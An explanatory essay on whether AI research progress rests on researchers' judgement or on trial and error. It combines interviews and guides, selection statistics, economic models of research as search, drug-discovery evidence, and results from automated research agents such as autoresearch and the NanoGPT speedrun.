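# Does AI research progress depend on researchers' judgement, or is it close to random trial and error?

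## The question and how AI research is done

Nearly all of today's AI systems come from machine learning, in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. These systems have improved through many changes to how people build and train them, including new neural network designs, new training objectives and better ways of selecting data. Theory gives only weak guidance about which change will help, so researchers test many candidates, and most fail.

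Researchers disagree about what drives progress in AI research. On one view, it comes from people who can tell a promising idea from a poor one before they put much work into it. On the other, it comes mainly from running enough experiments, and people credit insight only after something has worked. Hardly anyone fully holds either view. The dispute is about how much better good judgement does than chance, and the answer may differ between parts of the research process.

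### The research loop

Most machine learning projects repeat one cycle. A researcher proposes a change to an existing method, decides whether to test it, runs the experiment, compares the result with a baseline (the existing method, run under the same conditions) and keeps or drops the change. In an interview that 许 reported in *前OpenAI研究副总裁：人类研究员的时间还剩2年*, Jerry Tworek, a former vice president of research at OpenAI, said that after someone forms a hypothesis, writes the code and gets a small experiment to work, dozens of people may need months to repeat it at full scale.

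An activation function is a simple formula that a neural network applies to the numbers passing through its layers. A common one, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers alone. Suppose a researcher suspects that a smoother curve would work better. The researcher trains two small language models that differ only in this formula, on the same text and with the same amount of compute, the processing power used for training and experiments. The researcher then scores each model on how badly it predicts the next word, so lower is better. The baseline scores 3.00 and the new version 2.99.

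That may or may not be an improvement. Training involves random choices, such as the network's starting values and the order in which it sees the data, and a number called the seed fixes them. If the researcher trains the baseline five times with different seeds and the scores range from 2.98 to 3.02, chance could easily produce a gap of 0.01. If the five scores all fall within 0.001 of each other, the gap is probably real for models of this size. It may not hold in a model a thousand times larger, and checking that is expensive.

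A bad score is ambiguous too. The new formula might need a different learning rate (the size of the steps by which training adjusts the network) and could look worthless with the old one. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led the training work behind ChatGPT, dwells on this difficulty in his guide for newcomers, *An Opinionated Guide to ML Research* (2020). He warns that one wrong detail can hide every sign that a good idea works, while other ideas will fail however long anyone works on them. The two cases look much the same to the researcher working on the idea.

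The hit rate is the share of tested ideas that are real improvements. A group with a hit rate of 2% that tests 200 ideas a year should find about four improvements. It could find eight by choosing ideas well enough to double its hit rate, or by testing twice as many. This calculation counts all improvements equally, although one large improvement can outweigh many small ones. Experiment throughput is the number of experiments a group can run in a given time, weighted by their size. It is limited by compute and by the time spent waiting for results. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, described the effect of waiting in an interview that 许 reported in *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！*. He said that progress in mathematics depends almost entirely on thinking, whereas people in machine learning must train a model and see the result before they can plan much of what comes next.

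Researchers can use judgement at every step of the loop. The alternative is undirected search, which means testing candidates without using any expectation about which will succeed.

| Step | What a researcher decides | What undirected search would do |
|---|---|---|
| Producing ideas | Which weakness to attack, and what might fix it | Generate variations on the existing method, whatever their prospects |
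| Choosing among ideas | Which candidates deserve compute | Test all of them, or draw lots |
| Planning experiments | Model size, settings, length of run, when to give up | Work through a fixed list of settings |
| Reading results | Whether a difference is real and will hold at larger scale | Keep whatever scored best |

### What research judgement covers

Research judgement is skill at choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue and at drawing conclusions from them. Researchers often call it "research taste", though their definitions vary. Chris Olah, known for his work on understanding the insides of neural networks, defines it narrowly in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) as, roughly, the ability to choose good problems. Others extend the term to every decision in a project that has no obvious right answer, such as whether an odd result deserves a closer look or whether an experiment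 could distinguish between two explanations.

The wide definition is more useful here, provided that it keeps the choice of a problem separate from the choice of experiments within that problem. Some researchers call these strategic and tactical taste, respectively. Someone could be good at one and poor at the other. Researchers can also learn tactical taste faster, because they see the results of an experiment within hours or days. They may wait months or years to find out whether a problem was a good choice, and they will make few such choices in a career. We might therefore expect their judgement to be more reliable about experiments than about problems.

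In his doctoral work, Schulman made the strategic choice to pursue a specific goal, which was to make a simulated humanoid learn to run by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for what it does. When DeepMind showed that a method called Q-learning could master Atari games, many researchers rushed to improve it. Schulman had already explored Q-learning for locomotion and concluded that it suited the task badly, so he made the tactical choice to stay with another family, policy gradient methods. That work led to PPO, an algorithm that researchers have since used very widely. Because his tactical choice was based partly on trials he had already made, it is hard to separate judgement from trial and error here, and a good part of what looks like judgement may be the memory of earlier experiments.

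Schulman recommends starting from a goal. A researcher who instead reads a paper and thinks of a way to improve on it is likely to pursue the same idea as someone else, because many others read the same papers and have similar ideas.

Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at the company Baseten, makes a related distinction between research that optimises a clearly specified objective and open-ended science, where nobody can specify the objective in advance. 张 reports this distinction in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese account of a podcast discussion from September 2026. The activation-function project is the first kind of research, because the score determines which version is best. Deciding that next-word prediction was worth scoring in the first place is open-ended science.

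### Three meanings of "random"

Arguments about luck in research often mix different claims. The strictest is that researchers are equally likely to try any option. Almost nobody works that way. A researcher looking for an activation function, for example, never considers most of the formulas one could write down, because they would stop a network from learning.

A weaker claim is that the choice is blind. The psychologist Donald Campbell used the phrase "blind variation" in 1960 for trials that someone produces without knowing beforehand which will succeed. He stressed that such trials need not be equally likely and can even follow a strict system. A researcher who tries learning rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 in that order isn't choosing at random, but the search is still blind if the researcher has no idea which will do best. Blindness is also a matter of degree. A researcher who predicts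 results slightly better than guesswork is searching slightly less blindly, and that small advantage may make a large difference over hundreds of trials.

Campbell's account requires selective retention as well as blind variation, so something has to keep the good trials and discard the rest. A blind search can therefore make steady progress as long as the test that selects trials is sound. If the test is noisy, as with the five seeds above, the search will keep some trials that did well by chance. So judgement might help little in choosing ideas but still help a great deal in interpreting results.

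The third claim is only that outsiders could not have predicted the outcome, which is little evidence of how the insiders chose. A laboratory may have run fifty small tests before it announces a method that surprises everyone else. Outsiders may also forecast a total quite accurately even when nobody can foresee the individual events, as insurers do with car accidents. A smooth trend in AI progress is therefore compatible with both blind choice and excellent judgement.

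The activation function SwiGLU, now used in many large language models, shows that a choice can be random in one of these senses but not in others. The researcher Noam Shazeer introduced it as a variation on gated linear units, which other researchers had already used with success in language models, so the choice was far from equal-chance and not wholly blind. But his paper offers no explanation of why SwiGLU works: "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence." Morris (2026), in *Zen and the Art of AI Research*, takes the line as a nod to the randomness of successful ideas. Shazeer did lack an explanation, but a person can have a fair idea that something will work without being able to say why.

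### The two positions

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer who argued early on that neural networks would keep improving with size, makes the case for trial and error. In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, from August 2024, Branwen says neural networks are so sensitive to small choices that a minor change in a setting can decide whether a method works at all. A researcher with enough compute for only a few runs will usually see failure and move on. One with more compute can keep trying until something works, then simplify it, find out why it worked and end up with a method robust enough for anyone to use. The researcher then writes the paper as if the explanation had come first.

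According to Branwen, this habit misleads even people who know better. Researchers remember the luck in their own projects but treat it as unusual, and assume that other laboratories make progress through deep thought. Branwen once believed that better algorithms required deep insight, but now thinks that compute, trial and error and serendipity play enormous roles everywhere. He cites ResNets, a design for very deep networks, as one product of trial and error.

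This is one well-read observer's account of the literature, without a count of cases. It also supports the claim that progress needs compute better than the claim that judgement is useless. Branwen says that old papers are full of completely correct ideas that their authors could not test properly. If so, some people had the right ideas decades early, but nobody could tell those ideas from the wrong ones until there was enough compute. Branwen doesn't dismiss taste in general either. In the same interview, Branwen expects choosing to be the last part of the work that people keep, with a human at the top of a company of AIs accepting some proposals and rejecting others.

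Morris leans the same way on a smaller scale, writing that insights come "seemingly at random" and that a beginner's exact topic does not matter much. But Morris also makes a strategic judgement, advising beginners against any topic that has been popular for less than six months.

Schulman's guide argues that choosing the right problem matters even more than technical ability. He writes that ideas are easy to come by, and that the skill lies in deciding which one to work on and carrying it out well. When very clever and hard-working people fail to do great research, he thinks the main reason is that they work on unimportant problems. As evidence that taste can spread from person to person, he points out that influential work clusters in a few groups. He thinks their members stay slightly ahead because they have more expertise around them, not because they are dramatically cleverer than everyone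 else. The clustering is real, but it is weak evidence for judgement in particular, because such groups have often had more compute as well, and hear about each other's failures before anyone publishes.

Schulman and Branwen largely agree about what daily research work is like. Both say that a good idea can fail because of a detail. Branwen concludes that researchers need compute for more attempts, while Schulman concludes that they give up too early and should stay with a problem longer. Schulman's advice requires some sense of which problems are worth the extra time. The two disagree about whether anyone can have that sense in advance, and how often it is right.

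Schulman's more recent remarks give some support to each side. They come from the September 2026 discussion with O'Neill and Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra. In the transcript, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Schulman says that AI models still hold research back where their judgement is worse or they cannot check themselves well enough. A model that writes far more code than a person does not make that person 100 times more productive. But in the part of the conversation that 张 translated, he also recalls that people at OpenAI in its early days doubted that next-word prediction would lead to intelligence. The important parts of language seemed to make up so little of the score that noise would hide them. These people had respectable arguments but were wrong. Schulman adds that the most important advances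 have often been kinds of generalisation that nobody had any reason to expect.

O'Neill credits human intuition for the same episode, in which Alec Radford of OpenAI chose to predict the next word across huge amounts of text while DeepMind was pursuing intelligence through games. One success is not enough to decide between these readings. If ten able researchers back ten different directions, one of them may well look like a visionary afterwards. But O'Neill also applies the idea to his own work. He expects a tenfold gain in researchers' productivity to take five to ten years, where Schulman says two, because he regards his own capacity to absorb information and pick the best next experiment as the bottleneck. Millidge thinks the difficulty lies in the whole loop, because an AI system that improves itself would have to set a goal, pursue it, judge the result and set another, for a long time,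 without going off course.

Tworek's account falls between the two positions. He says that people still supply the insight and direction while AI agents carry out the experiments, and that agents are not yet good at open exploration or at forming precise hypotheses. Yet he attributes the lack of a replacement for the transformer, the network design behind most large language models, to the difficulty of trying alternatives. They were hard to code, and testing them at scale took compute and staff that few researchers could get. Tworek now runs a company that aims to automate research, so he has an interest in easier trials being what the field lacks. Brown was asked how much progress OpenAI would lose if it had the world's smartest people but 100 times less compute. He said that progress would clearly slow, but not by a factor of 100.

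### What could decide the matter

Forecasters care about this question because AI systems are taking over the work of running experiments. If the pace of research depends mainly on how many experiments are run, that alone could speed it up greatly, until compute runs short. If it depends mainly on judgement, the gain will stay modest until the systems also get good at choosing which experiments to run. In *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI*, the policy researcher Helen Toner lists a lack of research judgement, along with bugs and physical constraints, among the things that may slow AI's contribution to improving AI.

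Testimony from successful researchers cannot settle the question, because researchers who had equally good judgement but bad luck write fewer guides. A more direct test is to have a judge rank several untested ideas, then run the experiments and compare the results with the ranking. A judge with no insight will do no better than chance. Automated searches can show how far a program gets by varying a method and keeping what works, especially when compared with a purely random search that uses the same amount of compute. Giving people or AI systems equal compute and letting them choose their own experiments tests planning, and repeating runs with different seeds reveals how many reported gains were noise. Career records could show whether the same people keep succeeding, but only after accounting for the compute and colleagues they had. For past breakthroughs, notebooks and recollections of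 what people tried and abandoned are better evidence than the published papers, if Branwen is right about how researchers write papers.

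## What good judgement is worth compared with more experiments

The amount of testing that judgement can replace depends on how well anyone can predict results and how much ideas differ in value. With a few assumptions about both, we can calculate this amount using standard statistics.

### Choosing from a pool of ideas

Suppose a group has a pool of untested ideas whose values follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Most ideas are close to average and very few are far above it. The standard deviation measures how spread out the values are. About one idea in six is more than one standard deviation above average, and about one in 44 is more than two above. The average idea probably does nothing or makes things worse, so an idea can be slightly above average and still be useless.

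Undirected search tests n of these ideas in no particular order and keeps the best. On average, the best of 10 lies 1.54 standard deviations above the average idea, the best of 100 lies 2.51 above and the best of 1,000 lies 3.24 above. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula that closely approximates this expected maximum for any n up to 100 million: (0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴. The maximum grows very slowly with n, so a group that runs 1,000 tests instead of 10 does 100 times the work to find an idea about twice as far above average.

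Now suppose that a judge predicts the value of every idea before anyone tests it. The foresight correlation, r, measures how closely predictions match results. It is 0 for a judge who guesses and 1 for one with perfect foresight. If predictions and results are jointly normal, which roughly means that a plot of one against the other forms an oval cloud around a straight line, then:

expected value of the judge's top choice = r × expected maximum of n draws

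This holds because an idea that the judge places two standard deviations above average is, on average, 2r standard deviations above average. The rest of its value is luck that the judge could not foresee, which averages out to zero. *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (Pham, 2020) uses the general form of this result to search large databases quickly and credits it to the statisticians David and Galambos. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI research, where a judge's top choice delivers, on average, a fraction r of the gain from the best idea in the pool. The best AI model tested in that paper had an r of about 0.7.

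If researchers' ratings of 100 ideas correlate with the results at r = 0.3, their top choice will on average be about 0.75 standard deviations better than the average idea (0.3 × 2.51). A group could do about as well by testing two or three ideas at random and keeping the best. With an r of 0.6, the top choice is about 1.5 standard deviations better than average, nearly as good as the best of ten ideas tested at random.

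A group usually tests a shortlist of ideas, though, rather than relying on one. Suppose a judge with an r of 0.3 picks 10 ideas out of 100.

1. The ten highest predictions lie, on average, 1.73 standard deviations above the average prediction. The true values of those ideas are therefore 0.3 × 1.73 = 0.52 above average.
2. The ten ideas still differ a great deal, because the judge foresaw only a small part of what makes them good. Their spread is about 0.96 standard deviations, almost as wide as that of the whole pool.
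3. Testing all ten and keeping the best adds 1.54 × 0.96 = 1.48.

The best idea on the shortlist is therefore about 2.0 standard deviations above the mean. Undirected search would need 27 trials to find one as good, compared with ten using this rather weak judge. If r is 0, the judge adds nothing, and the best of the ten is the usual 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If r is 0.6, the ten ideas average 1.04 standard deviations above the mean and the best is about 2.3 above it, which undirected search would need about 60 trials to match.

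The same calculation applies to hit rates. If the earlier group with 200 tests a year had 2,000 candidates and tested the 200 that a judge with an r of 0.3 ranked highest, its hit rate would rise from 2% to about 5.6%. It would then find about 11 improvements instead of four. With an r of 0.6, it would find about 23.

These gains arise only when a group has more ideas than it can test. A group that has ten ideas and can run ten tests will test them all, so it doesn't need to rank them. Bansal and colleagues point out that AI systems now propose ideas quickly and with few resources while training runs remain slow, which makes choosing among ideas more valuable. The example also assumes that predictions take almost no resources, that all tests take the same amount and that each test reveals an idea's true value.

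### How a judge barely better than chance can be worth so much

Pairwise accuracy is easier to picture than a correlation. It is how often a judge who sees two ideas picks the one that later performs better, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

One measure converts into the other. Take two ideas at random. The judge is right whenever the gap between the two predictions points the same way as the gap between the two results, and these gaps also have a correlation of r. For jointly normal quantities, the chance that both point the same way is 1 − θ/π, where θ is the angle whose cosine is r. Pham attributes this formula to earlier work by Goemans and Williamson and by Charikar. It simplifies to:

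pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

An accuracy of 60% therefore corresponds to an r of about 0.31, and 75% to about 0.71. The table shows the results when judges of different ability pick 10 ideas out of 100 and all 10 are tested.

| Foresight correlation (r) | Pairwise accuracy | Best idea found, in standard deviations above average | Undirected trials needed to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.54 | 10 |
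| 0.15 | 55% | 1.78 | 17 |
| 0.3 | 60% | 2.00 | 27 |
| 0.45 | 65% | 2.18 | 42 |
| 0.6 | 70% | 2.33 | about 60 |

A judge who is right 60% of the time is worth nearly three times as many experiments. Someone watching that judge might still reasonably conclude that the judge knew very little, because four in ten answers would be wrong.

This is partly because random pairs are a hard test. Most ideas lie near the middle of the pool, so most pairs are close calls in which even a good judge does little better than chance. A shortlist uses only the top of the ranking. If the same judge compares an idea from the top tenth of the ranking with one from the bottom tenth, the judge will choose correctly about 78% of the time.

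Undirected search also runs into diminishing returns early, so a little foresight is enough to beat it comfortably. The judge improves the average shortlisted idea by only half a standard deviation, but a group without a judge must run many more trials to gain that much.

### Several decisions in a row

A project usually involves a series of choices. Suppose an attempt succeeds only if the researcher gets four decisions right. A researcher who is right 80% of the time on each decision succeeds in 0.8⁴, or 41%, of attempts. One who is right 60% of the time succeeds in 13%. The better researcher needs 2.4 attempts on average to succeed, and the other needs 7.7. With ten decisions, the success rates are 11% and 0.6%, a ratio of about 18 to 1.

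But this assumes that nobody notices a mistake until the end. If both researchers can check each decision immediately and retry the wrong ones, the one with better judgement needs an average of 5 tries to complete the four steps and the other needs 6.7, so most of the advantage disappears. Good judgement is therefore worth most where feedback is slow, as in choosing a problem, which is also where researchers get the least practice.

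### What undirected search achieves by itself

Economists have modelled how research would progress if it consisted only of random draws. *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research* (Evenson and Kislev, 1976) treats each trial of, say, a new crop variety as one draw from a fixed distribution of yields. Growers adopt the best variety in a batch if it yields more than the one they have.

Evenson and Kislev illustrate this with an exponential distribution, in which high values are rare but less so than under a bell curve. The expected best of n draws is proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n. That sum is 2.9 for 10 draws, 5.2 for 100 and 7.5 for 1,000, so each tenfold increase in testing adds about the same amount. Each extra trial is worth less than the one before, and research stops when the expected gain from another trial falls below its cost.

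In the model, technology can start improving again only if the distribution of what researchers test changes, and basic research changes it by raising the average quality. If basic knowledge advances at a steady rate and the number of trials stays constant, technology eventually improves at the same rate as basic knowledge. More trials narrow the gap between technology and basic knowledge but don't make technology improve any faster in the long run.

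The idea of measuring judgement by the number of trials it saves came from the history of sugarcane breeding. Between 1929 and 1939, a research station in Barbados had to test about 13,000 seedlings from random crosses for each commercially successful variety. When breeders instead chose parents for the traits they wanted, they needed about 1,800 seedlings per success for the first five varieties and 2,700 for the next nine. Random crossing therefore took five to seven times as many trials. This probably overstates the value of judgement, because work on random crosses had begun in 1880 and produced ten important varieties between 1902 and 1912, so the varieties that were easiest to find had already been found by the 1930s.

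In *The Evenson-Kislev "Research As Search" Model and the Green Revolution* (2005), the same two economists call such improvements to the pool "recharge". They report that international breeding centres employed under 5% of the scientists working on ten major food crops in developing countries, but made the crosses behind 36% of the modern varieties released there. The centres had large collections of breeding material, so the figure may reflect a better pool as much as better choices. An AI research group may likewise seem to have excellent judgement because it has better starting points.

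Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, modelled research as random draws of new techniques to explain why the number of patents had stayed roughly constant for forty years while research employment rose sharply. As the best known technique improves, fewer draws beat it, so it takes more researchers to produce the same number of breakthroughs. Productivity can still grow steadily if the values of the draws follow a Pareto distribution, in which enormous values are rare but far more common than under a bell curve.

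*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) shows that after K independent draws, the chance that the next draw beats the best so far is about 1/K, whatever the distribution. The shape of the distribution determines how large the improvement is when it comes. The middle column below gives the growth rates that Jones derives, leaving out constants, and the last column applies them to a field that raises its total from 100 tests to 10,000.

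| Distribution of idea values | How the best of K draws grows | Best of 10,000 compared with best of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | √(log K) | 1.5 times |
| Exponential | log K | 1.9 times |
| Lognormal (the logarithm of the value is normal, with a standard deviation of 1) | exp(√(log K)) | about 4 times |
| Pareto with exponent 2 | √K | 10 times |

A laboratory that runs 100 times as many experiments without choosing them any better will see disappointing gains if ideas in AI research resemble the first two rows, which better fit a field that advances through many small refinements. It will see large gains if they resemble the last row, which better fits a field that depends on a few inventions such as the transformer.

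Foresight is still useful when the value of ideas has a fat tail. If the tail stretches the values without changing their order, a shortlist that matched 27 random trials still roughly matches them, and both are worth more than before. But r is an average over all ideas, and with a fat tail a few ideas hold most of the total value. A judge could rank ordinary ideas well and still miss those few. Schulman's remark that the most important advances were often ones nobody had reason to expect suggests that researchers may miss them too.

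Jones also shows that a thin tail can support steady exponential growth if the number of draws grows extremely fast. New ideas often combine old ones, and N ingredients that a recipe can include or leave out make 2ᴺ possible recipes. Thirty ingredients make over a billion. Jones recalls the economist George Akerlof suggesting that most such combinations would be bad, like chicken ice cream. In the model, researchers learn the value of every recipe, but a laboratory that has to train a network to evaluate each one could never test them all. AI research could grow this way only if researchers had a quick way to reject nearly all combinations without testing them, and their judgement might provide one.

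As evidence for thin tails, Jones cites large increases in patents and academic publications, since a field that advances through small ideas must find more and more of them. Those increases are hard to reconcile with the flat patent numbers that Kortum set out to explain, and firms can file more patents without having more ideas. In any case, the growth of the whole economy is weak evidence about the tail in one young field.

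### Drug discovery

Drug discovery is the best-studied case of a field that greatly increased its throughput and got less for its money. Scannell and Bosley (2016) note in *When Quality Beats Quantity* that the inflation-adjusted cost of each new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010. Over the same period, chemists became able to make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year, and automated screening later cut the cost of testing a collection of compounds tenfold.

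In Scannell and Bosley's model, every candidate drug has a true clinical value and a score from a cheaper test, which might be a laboratory assay, an animal experiment or an expert's gut feeling. They call the correlation between score and true value, r, the test's predictive validity. Researchers take forward the candidates that score above a threshold, and the model calculates what share of these work. Over much of the range they examined, raising the correlation by 0.1 improved that share more than scoring ten times as many candidates. When good candidates were rare, a gain of 0.1 could make up for as much as a 100-fold difference in the number of candidates scored.

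The selection formula gives a similar answer. Suppose a company scores 10,000 candidates and develops the top scorer. The expected maximum of 10,000 draws is 3.85, so a test with an r of 0.4 finds a candidate worth 0.4 × 3.85 = 1.54 on average. Raising r to 0.5 increases this to 1.93. To match that with the original test, the company would have to score about a million candidates, since 0.4 × 4.86 = 1.94. The formula also explains another of their results, that extra throughput is nearly useless when validity is very low, because any gain from scoring more candidates is multiplied by r.

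Several mediocre tests don't easily replace one good one. Scannell and Bosley define a good candidate as one in the top tenth, and they let the top-scoring tenth pass each test. One test with a correlation of 0.9 screens 14 candidates for every good one it finds. Two tests in a row at 0.7 screen 33, and three at 0.6 screen 70. The single strong test also lets through a smaller share of bad candidates.

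The history of drug discovery offers some evidence that choosing a better test can matter more than running more tests. *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, by Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, reports that researchers around 1930 who tried a few hundred compounds in living animals found more antibacterial drugs than later companies that screened about 10 million against isolated molecular targets. They hypothesise that disease models across the industry became worse at predicting which drugs would work in patients because the best models had already led to good treatments, and research moved on to diseases with worse models. The early researchers also had the advantage of working in a new field, where they did not have to improve on the drugs that now exist.

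Drug companies can rarely check the hypothesis directly, because the drugs they reject never reach patients. Scannell and colleagues add that telling a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.7 with confidence would take hundreds of cases. Managers tend to focus on throughput instead, because it is easy to count. AI laboratories, by contrast, can test some of the ideas their researchers rejected and find out how good the predictions were.

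What the drug model suggests for AI research depends on what the score represents. If it is a researcher's hunch about an idea, improving judgement matters more than running more experiments. But the score could equally be the result of a small training run that stands in for a large one, and then the priority is to make small runs better predictors of large ones. Better prediction is worth more than it seems in both cases, though some of it may come from well-designed experiments and owe little to researchers' taste.

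### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The figures so far treat ideas as independent, but real ideas come in related groups. If 100 ideas all rest on the same assumption, and that assumption accounts for half of the variation in their value, the best of them is worth on average only as much as the best of 16 independent ideas. Raising throughput by testing many versions of one idea therefore achieves less than testing the same number of independent ideas. But related ideas let a researcher learn from each result. When one version fails badly, the others become less promising, and a group that runs its experiments one at a time can use that to pick the next one.

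A judge's r also depends on which ideas are being judged. If a judge has an r of 0.6 over all the ideas that people suggest, the correlation between predictions and results is only about 0.3 within the tenth that this judge likes best, because the obviously bad ideas are gone and the remaining predictions are close together. Studies that ask experts to rank ideas which other experts have already selected will therefore underestimate the rankers' judgement, and studies that pad the list with hopeless ideas will overestimate it.

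The pool of ideas also changes over time. Researchers learn what works from past results, and a new method can make that experience misleading just when it opens up the largest gains. Scannell and Bosley borrow the term "domains of validity" from physics, where classical mechanics predicts the orbits of Neptune's moons but fails for electrons in atoms. A researcher's sense of what helps a small image classifier may similarly fail for other models. As the baseline improves, fewer ideas beat it, so a judge whose r stays the same will be wrong more often about which ones do.

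Finally, several judges may be little better than one if they tend to agree. If five judges each have an r of 0.3 and make unrelated errors, averaging their predictions gives an r of about 0.58, nearly as good as the strongest judge in the table. If their predictions correlate with each other at 0.8, because they read the same papers and trained in the same groups, the average reaches only 0.33. A second opinion can even do harm. Scannell and Bosley find that adding a second test can lower the share of good candidates when it agrees closely with the first but tracks the truth poorly. Shared taste across a field also leads laboratories to spend compute on the same experiments. An idea that they all underrate may then go untested, however many laboratories there are, while undirected search would eventually reach it.

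## What search finds with little or no judgement

People decide what an automated search can vary and how to score the results, although nobody picks the winners in advance. In recent systems, a language model trained on the research literature proposes the variations. How much we can learn about judgement from a search therefore depends on what people decided before it began.

### Random search over settings and network designs

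Researchers must choose many settings before a training run, such as the learning rate and the number of layers. They long relied on experience and grid search, which tries every combination of a few values for each setting. In 2012 James Bergstra and Yoshua Bengio compared grid search with drawing each setting at random from a range. The random draws gave equally good or better results for a small fraction of the compute.

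Suppose a researcher has two settings to choose and time for nine trials. A grid tests three values of each setting. If only one setting matters, the grid's nine trials test only three values of it, while nine random trials test nine. Bergstra and Bengio found that only a few settings matter much on any one dataset, and that these differ between datasets, so a researcher can't easily tell beforehand which setting needs a finer grid.

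They also compared random search with expert tuning. Other researchers had tuned a network's 32 settings for seven datasets, using both careful manual trials and grid search. Random search over the same settings did equally well on four datasets, better on one and worse on two.

Random search can succeed in relatively few draws when good combinations are common in the range it covers. If 5% of the combinations give good results, 60 random draws have a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). But someone has to choose the range, and that choice determines what share of the combinations are good. If the range were so wide that only one in a million was good, the search would need about three million draws for the same chance.

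Random search did almost as well as more elaborate methods at designing networks. In neural architecture search, a program chooses a network's layout, and many groups built methods that learned which layouts to try next. In 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar tested random search on one standard problem each in language modelling and image classification. When they stopped unpromising runs early, random search did at least as well as ENAS, a leading method. It did better still when the candidate designs shared one set of trained weights instead of each being trained separately.

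In such experiments, people had already done most of the design. The program filled in a small unit that the network repeats many times, choosing from a short list of operations that researchers already knew to be useful. People had decided how to stack the units and train the network. Almost any choice from the list gave a decent network, so a clever search could not beat a random one by much. The image search could not have found the transformer, because its list did not include the operation that transformers rely on. Random search looks good in a well-chosen space partly because someone used judgement to choose the space.

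### Language models that propose the changes

Newer systems use a language model to write new versions of a program instead of choosing from a fixed list. An automatic test scores each version, and the system builds further changes on those that score well. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025), for example, people supply a working program and a scoring function, and Gemini models rewrite parts of the program. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, list two of AlphaEvolve's results at Google, a 23% speed-up of an important piece of code used to train Gemini and a better scheduling rule that recovered 0.7% of the company's computing capacity worldwide. These are useful gains on systems that skilled engineers had already worked on, but they are selected successes, so they don't show how often the search succeeds.

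In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, in which an AI agent edits the training script of a small language model, trains the model for about five minutes on one GPU (the type of chip used for most AI training) and checks the score. In about two days, the agent tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, or just under 3%. Fortune (2026) reports that the 20 changes together made training 11% faster on a larger model, so at least some of the gains on the short runs were not luck. Karpathy also ran a bigger version on eight GPUs, which found 29 improvements in 276 experiments, or about 10%, according to the website Garry's List.

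Independent random draws would have produced fewer improvements. Under Jones's rule, the Kth draw beats all earlier ones with probability 1/K, so 700 fresh recipes would set a new best about seven times, and 276 would do so about six times. An autoresearch agent instead makes a small change to the best recipe so far, so its gains accumulate.

The changes were modest. Cunningham and Shetty mention adjusted constants in the optimiser (the rule that updates the network during training), an extra scaling factor and even a different random seed, which is not an improvement to the method. Karpathy called the adjustments real but not yet novel research.

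It would be useful to compare such a loop with random search over the same script, given equal compute. FML-Bench, a set of 18 machine learning research tasks, provides a weaker comparison. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) ranks an agent called AIDE-human above six others on this benchmark, including autoresearch and OpenEvolve, which evolves new programs from a population of earlier ones. But the paper also notes that the gaps between the leading agents are small compared with the variation across three seeds. As with architecture search, nobody has shown that an elaborate search method does much better than a simple one.

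### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, gives a longer record of what people and agents find. Contestants train a 124-million-parameter language model to a fixed score on eight GPUs as fast as they can. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, classified the 77 records that 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026. Training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

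Most of the speed-up came from ideas that METR rates as shallow (such as tuning a setting or upgrading a library) or moderate (adaptations that need some expertise). Together, these ideas made training about 21 times faster, which accounts for 4.4 of the roughly five halvings in training time. Techniques that contestants imported directly made training 6.7 times faster, techniques they adapted made it 3.0 times faster, and ideas invented in the contest made it only 1.6 times faster.

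These figures favour trial and error less than they seem to. One record cut training time by 30%, mainly by adopting a sophisticated library called FlexAttention. METR gives this as an example of a relatively shallow contribution, but other people had already done the hard thinking when they built the library. The speed-ups also don't measure how useful an idea is outside the contest. Muon, an optimiser that came from original research in the speedrun, saved 21% of the training time when it appeared, less than FlexAttention did, but developers have since used it to train large models such as Kimi K2. Inventions also became more common as existing techniques that were easy to adopt ran out, rising from one of the first 20 records to a third of the later ones.

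An AI agent shares credit with a person for four of the 77 records. METR rates all four as shallow or moderate, and none as an invention. One agent noticed that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months, which every human contestant had missed. METR points out that four randomly chosen recent human records would look much the same, so this small sample can't show that agents have shallower ideas. The records also leave out the failed attempts of both people and agents.

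Two groups then ran agents on the speedrun themselves and kept better counts. In July, METR (2026) gave six models up to $10,000 each, including GPU costs. The company Prime Intellect used a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time and allows changes only to the optimiser and related settings (*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun*, 2026).

| Search | What it could change | What people fixed | Trials | Result |
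|---|---|---|---|---|
| autoresearch | Training script of a small model | Score and length of each run | About 700 | About 20 changes kept, 11% faster training |
| Prime Intellect, two agents | Optimiser, schedules, starting values | Network, data and target score | About 10,000 | 2,930 steps, against a human record of 2,990 |
| METR, GPT-5.5 | Whole training recipe | GPUs, data and target score | About 650 | Five main changes, about 1% faster |

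METR's best result was a gain of about 1.5%, from Claude Opus 4.8. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, seemed to make progress during their runs, but all of it disappeared when METR retested their final recipes, because the models had kept lucky results. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the ideas from the two best models, but called them "mostly fiddling with knobs". The maintainer's favourite was a faster way to load data, which GPT-5.5 found by measuring where each training step lost time.

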